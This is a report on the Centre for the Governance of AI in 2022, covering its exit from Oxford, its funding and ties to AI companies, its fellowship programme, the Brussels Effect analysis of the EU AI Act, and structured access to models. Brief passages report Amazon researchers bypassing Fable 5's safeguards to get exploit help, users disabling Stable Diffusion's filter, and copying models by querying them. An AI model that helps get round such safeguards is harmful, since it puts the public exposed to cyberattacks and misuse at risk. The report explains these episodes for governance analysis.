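# The Centre for the Governance of AI in 2022

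## What was GovAI in 2022, and how independent was it?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. It developed within the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre on the long-term prospects of humanity. It left the university in late 2021, so 2022 was its first full year outside.

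AI governance researchers study which laws, institutions and company practices should steer the development and use of AI. They draw on law, political science, economics and computer science, and much of their work is meant for decision-makers, such as a ministry drafting a bill or a company deciding whether to release a model. They often refer to foundation models and compute. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which developers can build many products. For example, one language model may power a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, and researchers often measure it in arithmetic operations.

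OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so GovAI did nearly all of that year's work before most politicians had given AI much thought. In the European AI Fund's *Annual report 2022*, Catherine Miller wrote that the launch made AI catch the public imagination again, and that worry quickly followed wonder. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* that policymakers had awakened "quite abruptly" to what AI might do. Foundation models already existed before the launch, however, and OpenAI had offered access to its language model GPT-3 since 2020. The European Union had proposed its AI Act, a general law on AI, in April 2021 and was still negotiating it.

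### Leaving Oxford

Sources disagree about when GovAI began and when it became independent, mostly because they are dating different events. GovAI counts from 2016, when its work started; Garfinkel wrote at the start of 2026, in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), that the organisation was ten years old. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, says the centre was founded within the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 and became independent in June 2021. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.) The June date rests on a GovAI web page from that month. The formal exit seems to have come later. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that took GovAI in, dated it to November 2021 in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year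 Ended 30 June 2022*.

At the same time, GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, became its president, and Garfinkel, who had been there for five years, became acting director. A new advisory board had five members: Dafoe; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

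In *A Note from Ben Garfinkel, Acting Director*, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had mainly gained greater flexibility in hiring, raising money, running its operations and starting new programmes. He presented this as more a consequence of leaving the university than the reason for it. He mentioned no quarrel with the university and thanked it for providing "an excellent initial home". He hoped to use the new freedom to organise an annual conference for the field, offer research prizes and bring research closer to policy. GovAI announced its first conference for autumn 2022 and spring seminars with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether the conference took place.

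### A project inside a charity

"Independent" meant independent of Oxford. Legally, GovAI in 2022 was a joint project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which renamed itself Effective Ventures Foundation that August, and its American sister charity, rather than a separate body. The Centre was its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that legally houses a project, employs its staff and holds its money while the project runs its own work.

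The sponsor's trustees held legal responsibility but left each project's daily operations to its director, so the arrangement probably had little effect on what GovAI researchers wrote. GovAI's own board could advise, but it was not yet a board of directors. Two of its members were also trustees of the sponsor, McCauley throughout 2022 and Ord until the end of July.

This lasted three years. In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all their projects into separate organisations and eventually wind the charity down, so the push for full independence came at least partly from them. GovAI left on 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. It now consists of an American non-profit and its British subsidiary. The advisory board then became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Cotra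 stepped down, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

### Money

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 for the years ahead. In the year to 30 June 2022, its sponsor's British and American charities together recorded £5,613,273 of income that donors had restricted to GovAI, and £701,523 of spending. Some of that income is probably also counted in the $3.8 million. Much of the gap between income and spending arose because GovAI had been running under its new sponsor for less than eight months and was still hiring. It ended the period with £4,911,750, seven times what it had spent. Spending through the British charity alone then tripled, from £683,938 to about £2.09 million in the year to June 2023.

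Garfinkel thanked five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund), and one donor who gave through an intermediary, Effective Giving. According to the EA Forum entry, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund over $600,000, and EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, over $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 80% of that total, though the entry leaves out at least two of the donors Garfinkel thanked. Some of the grants were small. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists one of $19,200 for a single research assistant.

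A research group with one dominant funder has a reason to choose topics that the funder likes, even if nobody asks it to. GovAI's ties also went beyond funding. Cotra, one of its five advisers, worked for Open Philanthropy. GovAI's sponsor depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its income and also ran EA Funds. GovAI has acknowledged its reliance on "a small number of primary funders" and promised to broaden its support, with plans to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later it was planning the same hire for 2025, so progress looks slow. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was still among the main donors in 2025.

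### The collapse of FTX

GovAI's legal position mattered most in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. GovAI's sponsor had received £1,478,708 from FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Foundation, in the year to June 2022, and one of the sponsor's trustees was the foundation's chief executive. The foundation had briefly been a major funder of work on global catastrophic risk, according to the *2022 Annual Report* of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank.

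The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the sponsor in December 2022. The sponsor set aside all the money it had received from the FTX Foundation. It later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate £3,340,021, a sum given in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023*. In May 2024 the Commission found that the trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties.

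GovAI itself probably held little or no FTX money. Garfinkel's list of funders for 2021 does not include the FTX Foundation. The sponsor kept a separate fund for projects that the foundation supported, and GovAI is not among the projects that FTX's collapse left in deficit. GovAI's British fund also shows only one transfer, an incoming £50, in the year when the sponsor set the FTX money aside.

That falls short of proof. The American charity held nearly half of GovAI's income in the year to June 2022, about £2.78 million, and the joint accounts do not break it down by donor. They also list a grant of £520,617 to GovAI without naming the original donor, though the grant may simply have come through EA Funds. Even with no FTX money of its own, GovAI was exposed to any large enough claim against its sponsor, which employed its staff and held its bank balance.

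### Ties to AI companies

GovAI's stated policy was to take no money from private companies. When Garfinkel's note appeared on the EA Forum, a reader quoted that policy and asked about one little-known donor. GovAI replied that the donor preferred to stay anonymous and removed its name. It also confirmed that the donor was a not-for-profit with funding from outside the AI industry, which outsiders have to take on trust.

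GovAI was more closely tied to AI developers through its people. Toner and McCauley both sat on OpenAI's board in 2022 and left in November 2023, after the board briefly dismissed Altman. By 2024 Dafoe, still GovAI's president, was directing work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Anne le Roux, who had helped run GovAI's move out of Oxford, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to the president of Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Emma Bluemke, who built up the fellowships, later joined Anthropic too.

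GovAI's mission is to help "key institutions" make better decisions. It counts AI companies among them, and it reports jobs at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as successes of its training. This view has some merit, because advice on managing a company's risks is likely to be better if the adviser knows how the company works, and a safety-minded employee may achieve more than an outside critic. But a researcher who hopes to work at one of three or four firms has a reason to go easy on them, and no funding policy removes that incentive. Dafoe and Cotra left the board in 2024, which removed one formal link to a company and one to the largest funder but did not change the job market for the staff.

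### The Policy Team, the Scholars and the fellows

In its first months outside Oxford, GovAI set up a Policy Team to study what governments and companies could do to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Markus Anderljung led the team as head of policy, and in 2022 he also went on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. GovAI's research that year covered the effect of EU rules outside the EU, access to powerful models, compute, company risk management and surveys.

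GovAI also wanted to produce people. It hired its first Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts with time for a research agenda of their own. For newcomers it offered three-month fellowships in summer and winter. As GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes them, fellows carry out a research project under a supervisor, learn about the field and meet the people in it. The programme had begun as a group of four with very little structure. It has since grown faster than anything else GovAI does:

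| Year | Fellows | Applications | GovAI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | – | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 36 (37 planned) | 9,700 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | $11.9 million |
| 2026 (plan) | about 100 | – | – |

The counts vary a little between documents. Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report puts the number of fellows at 74, while the chapter on training puts it at 81. The sponsor counted by financial year, and had 30 for the year to June 2023 and 39 for the year to June 2024.

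GovAI likes to cite Lennart Heim, who arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience and became a Research Scholar, then a staff researcher. Within about two years, governments were regularly asking for his advice on compute. He then left to lead a team at RAND, a large American research institute. Of the other early Scholars, one went on to lead a team at Demos, a British think tank, and another founded an organisation that arranges talks on AI governance between American and Chinese researchers. By early 2024, former fellows had taken jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI Now Institute, RAND and AI companies.

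It is unclear how much of this the programme caused, but fellows liked it. They gave it 9.2 out of 10 one year and 9.4 the next when asked whether they would recommend it to others. In GovAI's first full survey of former fellows, in 2024, respondents guessed on average that three months there had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by half. GovAI reported in 2026 that about 60% of alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

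The ratings measure satisfaction, and people can enjoy a fellowship that doesn't change their careers. The guesses about impact are weaker evidence than they look, because each respondent has to imagine a life without the fellowship, and those who did well out of it may be keener to answer. The 60% figure is at least an observed outcome, but it partly reflects selection. GovAI picked 24 people from 670 applications in 2023 and 36 from 9,700 in 2024, choosing them for their promise in AI governance at a time when governments and companies were hiring for it more than ever. Many would have found such jobs anyway. The applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a natural comparison group. If far fewer than 60% of them were working in AI governance a year later, the case for the fellowship would be much stronger.

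## Would the EU's AI rules shape AI outside Europe?

In August 2022 GovAI published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann, an economics fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung. The EU had not yet passed its AI Act, but EU politicians were already saying it would have worldwide influence, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, had. Siegmann and Anderljung examined whether this was likely and tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread, through companies' choices and through other countries' laws.

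### The Act as proposed

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities, subliminal manipulation that causes harm and, with some exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems could go on sale only after checks. This level covered AI in products that already needed outside safety checks, such as medical devices and machinery, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, grading students, credit scoring and border control. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes, needed a notice telling people they were dealing with AI. Everything else was minimal risk and faced no new duties.

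Most of the draft's requirements applied to companies that provide high-risk systems. They would have to manage risks, meet standards for training data, write technical documentation, keep records and explain the system to its users. They would also have to make it accurate, robust and secure, allow for human oversight, and keep monitoring it after sale. For most of the listed purposes, a company could certify its own system. Companies could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for breaking a ban or the data rules. For most other breaches, the limit was €20 million or 4%.

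The draft AI Act required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which no large data set is, and negotiators were already softening the phrase in early 2022. The risk-management duty in Article 9 also needed interpretation. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, written in 2022 and published in 2023, Jonas Schuett, a legal researcher at GovAI, explained whom the article bound, what each step required and how authorities could enforce it. The paper was meant to help companies comply, and to help the people who were still revising the draft or writing technical standards to support it.

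The Commission estimated that the rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. It called this a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies were not yet meeting any of the requirements. An earlier study for the Commission had put the figure as high as 17%. The Commission also estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, drawing on estimates as high as 22%. Multiplying the two ranges suggests, very roughly, that the high-risk duties would directly cover 1–3% of the world market, so any large effect on the rest would have to come from diffusion.

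### One version or two?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. Bradford argued that the EU can set rules for the world without seeking anyone's agreement, because companies want access to its consumers and often find it easiest to follow one strict set of rules everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung broke this into two decisions. When the EU brings in a new rule, a company has to decide whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it has to decide whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a different version for other countries. A de facto effect occurs when it stays and sells the compliant product abroad. In their model, a company does this if, counting only sales outside the EU:

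R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version, and V₁ is its variable compliance costs, which grow with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the revenue and variable compliance costs of the non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of keeping two products.

In an invented example, a company's compliant version earns €100 million abroad and has variable compliance costs of €3 million, which leaves €97 million. The non-compliant version is slightly more attractive to buyers and earns €104 million. It has no variable compliance costs, but the company pays €1 million to meet other countries' rules and €10 million to keep a second product going (the duplication cost), which leaves €93 million. The company therefore sells the compliant version everywhere. If the duplication cost is only €2 million, the non-compliant version leaves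 €101 million, so the company sells both. The two options are equally profitable at a duplication cost of €6 million.

The condition leaves out the fixed cost of meeting the EU's rules, because a company that stays in Europe has to pay it either way. So an expensive rule can still spread beyond Europe if the expense is one-off, while a cheaper rule may stay in Europe if it requires more staff for every additional customer. Human oversight could be such a rule. The model also assumes that a product that meets the EU's rules meets everyone else's. If another large country passes a conflicting rule, the company may need two versions whatever they cost.

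Five factors make a de facto effect more likely:

- **Market properties.** A large EU market gives companies a reason to stay, but they must also sell elsewhere. EU chemicals rules spread because chemical companies trade globally, while its metals rules did not, because that industry is mostly regional.
- **Stringency.** The EU's rules must be stricter than other countries' in at least some respect.
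- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU must be able to write workable rules and enforce them. This was a weak point, since the Commission expected only 1–25 extra staff per member state to enforce the Act.
- **Inelasticity.** Buyers and sellers must not react much to higher prices or changes in quality. Otherwise the EU market shrinks, or foreign buyers choose a non-compliant rival.
- **Cost of differentiation.** Two versions must be expensive to maintain. This depends largely on how early in development they have to diverge. Tesla limited its Autopilot in Europe with a software update, which is cheap, whereas retraining a large model on different data is not.

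Bradford's theory also had five conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung widened "market size" to include how global and concentrated an industry is, and split regulatory capacity and inelasticity into parts. They also replaced Bradford's "indivisibility", the idea that a company cannot practically separate its products, with a comparison of costs. This last change is the most useful, because it replaces a yes-or-no property with one that can be estimated for each product. They also used "Brussels Effect" more loosely than Bradford, to cover any spread of EU rules abroad, to any degree, which makes the effect easier to find.

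### What they predicted

Conditions in the AI industry as a whole seemed to favour a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside Europe without being legally required to. Conditions seemed less favourable for the systems that the Act singled out, because many serve governments or national markets.

| Type of system | Forecast of a de facto effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery, toys | Likely where the Act adds new duties | Makers of medical devices, for example, tend to sell one product worldwide |
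| Foundation models | Likely for some | Retraining is costly, but the Act might not cover them |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Depends on whether one system serves many countries |
| Biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Compliance could reassure wary customers |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, but weak | A notice is cheap to add, and cheap to show only in Europe |
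| Credit scoring, policing, utilities | Unlikely | Markets are national or regional |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can drop the product in Europe and sell it elsewhere |

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* describes four channels for a de jure effect, in which other governments pass laws influenced by the EU's. A government may copy the EU's law because it expects the law to work. The EU may promote its approach through international bodies, such as those that write technical standards. Companies that already follow EU rules abroad may lobby for similar laws there, so that local rivals bear the same costs. The EU may also reward countries that have equivalent laws, for example with easier trade.

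They thought copying was the most promising channel. They found only one clear case of lobbying helping an EU rule to spread, an environmental management scheme that became an international standard in 1996. Rewards had helped the GDPR to spread, because countries with equivalent privacy laws can receive personal data from the EU more easily. The AI Act had no comparable mechanism.

They did not expect the US federal government to copy much directly from the EU. Any EU-style federal rules would probably start in states such as California. China was more likely to borrow from EU rules, as it had done with privacy and competition law, but not in ways that limited the state's own use of AI. It was also moving ahead of the EU on some topics, with rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022. A de facto effect was less likely in China, since most large Chinese technology companies either operated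 only in China or already sold different products abroad.

### Engler's case for a limited effect

Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, had reached a more skeptical conclusion two months earlier in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler reserved the term "Brussels Effect" for cases in which the EU sets the world's rules unilaterally. By that standard, even medical devices were a doubtful case. Engler agreed that manufacturers would follow the new rules worldwide to avoid running two production lines. But foreign manufacturers, foreign governments and international standards bodies would help write the detailed standards, so the EU would not be setting them alone.

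On 9 November 2022, Engler and Anderljung discussed their differences at an online event hosted by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank (*Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*). Anderljung suggested early on that they might agree on the substance and differ only in how they summed it up. This was largely true on medical devices, where Engler called the point definitional.

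They disagreed a little more about hiring software. Engler said that developers often build a separate model for each job opening, adapted to one employer's data and the local language. A company that already has hundreds of versions can easily make the European ones compliant and leave the rest alone. It might keep the same records everywhere but skip human oversight outside Europe, where nobody would check. LinkedIn is different because its algorithms draw on one worldwide network. Anderljung applied the same test to Uber, saying the EU's rules would probably affect its service elsewhere if one system assigns rides in many countries, but probably not if each market has its own. These cases all depend on the cost of differentiation, so Engler's example fits the GovAI model, though it narrows the range of cases in which the model predicts an effect.

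Engler was, surprisingly, more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that chatbot notices would spread beyond Europe. In the Brookings paper, Engler predicted that most websites would show the notices worldwide because adding a line of text is easy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that showing it only to Europeans would be just as easy, so the outcome would depend on whether customers elsewhere cared.

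Engler and Anderljung disagreed about foundation models. EU governments wanted to add duties for "general-purpose AI", a plan Engler called "deeply confused" because it had no clear definition and abandoned the principle of regulating AI by its use. Engler would have placed most of the responsibility on whoever puts a model to a high-risk use, provided that the developer shares the necessary information. Anderljung also disliked the term "general-purpose", but saw a reason to regulate developers. A security flaw in a model that thousands of products depend on harms all of them, and the companies that build those products may be unable to fix it.

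Both urged the EU not to rush the Act in order to be first. Anderljung argued that no other large jurisdiction was close to passing anything comparable, so the EU could take its time without losing its influence.

### Would it be a good thing?

A strong Brussels Effect spreads a law's flaws as well as its strengths. Siegmann and Anderljung were only about 75% confident that a stronger effect was desirable, and they thought improving the Act was more valuable than helping it spread. In the effect's favour, Anderljung argued in the debate that it works against the pressure on governments to attract companies with ever weaker rules.

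In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) developed the worry about mistakes. They agreed that the Act would probably have a limited Brussels Effect, but argued that it protects fundamental rights with tools designed for product safety because the EU's legislative powers left it little choice. Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty machine but less well for discrimination or surveillance, where each instance may be minor but the harm accumulates. Private standards bodies, whose discussions are technical and mostly closed to the public, would decide what the requirements meant in practice. If companies and governments elsewhere took compliance with the Act as proof that a system respected people's rights, they might stop looking for harms the Act misses.

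They also described a case in which EU influence could displace better rules. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, was drafting its own AI treaty based on rights and democratic principles. In November 2022 EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, aiming to keep the treaty consistent with the Act.

The argument is strongest where a country would otherwise have passed a law that protects rights better. Many countries would have passed no law at all, and for them an imperfect one may still be an improvement. Almada and Radu thought the harm was more likely to come from companies' practices than from copied laws, since most governments can add the protections the EU left out.

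### What has happened since

The Act became law in 2024 with its levels of risk intact and higher maximum fines. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The largest addition was a chapter on general-purpose models. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. All developers of general-purpose models must disclose certain information. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", a category defined partly by training compute, must also evaluate and manage that risk. In regulating these models, the EU moved toward Anderljung's position and away from Engler's.

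Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. This is the best evidence so far for the forecast about foundation models, because developers usually release the same model in Europe as elsewhere, and so a model tested for dangerous abilities before its European release has usually been tested for everyone. However, several signatories had published safety policies before the code existed, so it may have preserved existing practices more than it created new ones. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for these models only on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

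The forecasts for high-risk systems remain untested because the EU has postponed the duties. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that moved the deadline for the listed uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027 and for other high-risk duties to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). It also eased duties for smaller organisations and tightened restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for a European research project. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the EU had mainly bought itself time. But until the duties apply, a company deciding between one version and two has little reason to build the compliant version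 at all.

The EU requirement to notify people that they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. Engler's prediction about chatbots can now be tested by counting how many websites show this notice to visitors outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that developers might launch products elsewhere first if the EU's rules proved costly, and some companies have since held products back from Europe. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and a month later Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model there. But Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Meta's complaint was mainly about privacy rules, so neither case is strong evidence about the AI Act's effects. They fit better with another of the pair's suggestions, that the EU's new laws on digital markets and services might affect how large companies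 offer AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

### Did other countries copy the EU?

Similar laws are weak evidence that one influenced the other, because governments facing the same technology may independently reach the same answer. Siegmann and Anderljung proposed looking at who acted first and tracing how the influence spread.

If more countries now require notices for AI-generated content, the EU will deserve little of the credit, because other governments had similar rules first. California passed a law in 2018, three years before the Commission's draft, that required some bots to identify themselves. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's own duty took effect.

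Brazil is the clearest case of EU influence. In 2022 the lower house's rapporteur for an AI bill named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for proposed changes to it. In December 2024 the Senate passed a different bill which, like the Act, bans some uses and places extra duties on high-risk ones. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law that same month, five months after the EU published its own. The South Korean law took effect in January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. But its fines stop at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so South Korea may have borrowed the EU's categories but not its heavy penalties.

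In the United States, laws on frontier developers have come first from states such as California and New York, as predicted, but this doesn't show that those states were following the EU. Japan strengthened its privacy law and then received the EU's approval for easier data transfers under the GDPR. The AI Act offers no such reward, and the AI law that Japan passed in May 2025 has no penalties.

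## Who should have access to powerful AI models and the computing power behind them?

The EU's draft AI Act set conditions on selling AI for particular uses. It did not settle who should have access to powerful general-purpose models, and in 2022 developers were deciding that for themselves. Researchers at or close to GovAI studied two ways of controlling access. Developers can restrict what people do with a model, and governments can track or restrict the computing power that companies need to make one.

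### Release it or keep it back?

In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) began with a choice that developers face with each new model. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download, run and alter the model. That helps researchers and start-ups, but also fraudsters and propagandists, and the developer can never take the model back. If the developer keeps the model private, outsiders can't misuse it, but they also can't check it for dangers or put it to good use.

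Shevlane recommended a middle course called structured access, in which people use the model through a service that its developer controls. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 this way since 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and received the model's reply.

Shevlane wrote the paper as a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. It appeared in January 2022, with a revised version in April. Shevlane listed only the University of Oxford as an affiliation, so it isn't strictly a GovAI paper, but GovAI published Shevlane's summary on its blog, and Anderljung, Dafoe and Garfinkel commented on the work.

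### Limits that users can't remove

One of the two parts of structured access is use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. A company that doesn't want its language model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from the training data, but it would be simpler to vet customers and turn away anyone planning to use the model that way. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

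Controls on how a model is used do little if users can undo them, so the developer also needs controls on modifying and reproducing the model. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Even someone without the weights can send the model many questions and train a copy on the answers. Quotas on queries slow this but may not prevent it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying its Claude models this way.

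Releasing only part of a model doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers who built a chatbot called DialoGPT in 2019 worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot and get the same offensive replies.

A cloud service gives users the model's answers but not its weights. The developer can watch how people use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and tighten the rules when a new kind of misuse appears. Shevlane also described protections for models that run on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need these protections because they can't rely on an internet connection, but Shevlane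 thought the protections offered much less control than a cloud service does.

### What outside researchers need

Withholding the weights makes independent research harder. Researchers could use GPT-3's API to measure the model's truthfulness and bias, but they couldn't examine its internal workings. Shevlane suggested in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, the summary on GovAI's blog, that researchers could send their code to the developer, which would run it on the model and return only the results. Developers could also share copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so that outsiders could study how its abilities emerged, and they could give researchers deeper access than commercial users have. Shevlane left open how much of a model's workings a developer can expose before an attacker can reconstruct the model.

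These proposals would narrow the gap with open release, but they all need the developer's consent unless a law requires access. Researchers can test a downloaded model without asking anyone and repeat the experiment in ten years, but they can't count on doing either through an API, because the developer may refuse a request or retire the model. Even governments can depend on the developer's consent. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

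### Stable Diffusion

One developer's restrictions also become much less effective once another developer publishes an equally good model. On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Since April OpenAI had been offering a similar model, DALL·E 2, through a waiting list, with blocks on sexual and violent images. Stable Diffusion also came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code. Because the model ran on a good home graphics card, they could use it to make pictures that OpenAI refused to make. OpenAI dropped its waiting list a month after Stable Diffusion's release. It credited better safeguards, though competition may have played a part.

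Shevlane was right that a filter offers little protection once users have the weights. But OpenAI's caution delayed public access to this kind of model by only a few months. Image generators were fairly cheap to train, so a start-up could catch up quickly. Structured access should remain effective for longer where a model costs too much for most rivals to reproduce.

The largest language models are far more expensive, yet open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have stayed close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap to the strongest existing models is probably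 larger, because companies may reach a score privately well before they release anything. The gap also varies by skill, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider one in cybersecurity for the research group Epoch AI. A ban on open-weight models could in principle widen these gaps, but the US government debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

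### What a few months can buy

A delay of three to seven months does little to keep an ability out of the wrong hands for good. It helps more in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

Anthropic now releases its strongest models on roughly this principle. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Security teams can choose among three levels of access, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. Shevlane described this kind of "tiered access" in 2022, but as an extension of what OpenAI was already doing, so the resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic got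 the idea from the paper.

Some evidence suggests that the head start helps. Some organisations with early access to Mythos reported finding at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). However, Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the benefit depends on how many of those flaws the organisations fixed before rival models caught up.

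### Who decides?

Structured access lets a company decide who may use an important technology that it also profits from selling. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and leave developers to apply them, much as shops apply the legal drinking age. He also questioned whether publishing weights spreads power at all, since users can do as they like with the model but gain no say over what others do with it. Some technologies also mostly help people who are already powerful, such as AI surveillance software, which employers can install on workers' computers but workers can't install on their employers'.

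The surveillance example is a good one, but it doesn't apply to every model. A small company or a university in a poor country benefits a lot from a coding model that nobody can withdraw or reprice.

A government can restrict access to a company's AI models, as the US did in June 2026 when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide a way of exploiting them. Anthropic then suspended both models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Fable 5 returned with a filter that Anthropic said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests.

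Nobody could have recalled a published model in this way, so the episode supports Shevlane's case for keeping models in the cloud. It also shifted the problem of concentrated power from companies to governments, since one government's decision cut off customers around the world from a service.

### Models as a public resource

Good access tools are expensive because somebody has to run the servers, vet the users and watch for misuse. Few university labs can afford this. Shevlane suggested a shared hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use what.

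Congress had ordered plans for a National AI Research Resource, which would give American academics computing time and data. In April 2022, GovAI researchers Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that it should also offer structured access to large models. Under their proposal, researchers could use their computing budgets to study these models. They would have easy access to most but would have to apply to use the riskier ones.

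Their case rested largely on cost. Google had spent an estimated $9–17 million on training its language model PaLM, whereas a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of computing. For about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training one large model, the resource could give each of the 19,000 or so AI doctoral students in the United States enough for five such studies. Getting companies to take part was the harder problem. The three researchers suggested paying them, and starting with academics' own models to prove that the system worked.

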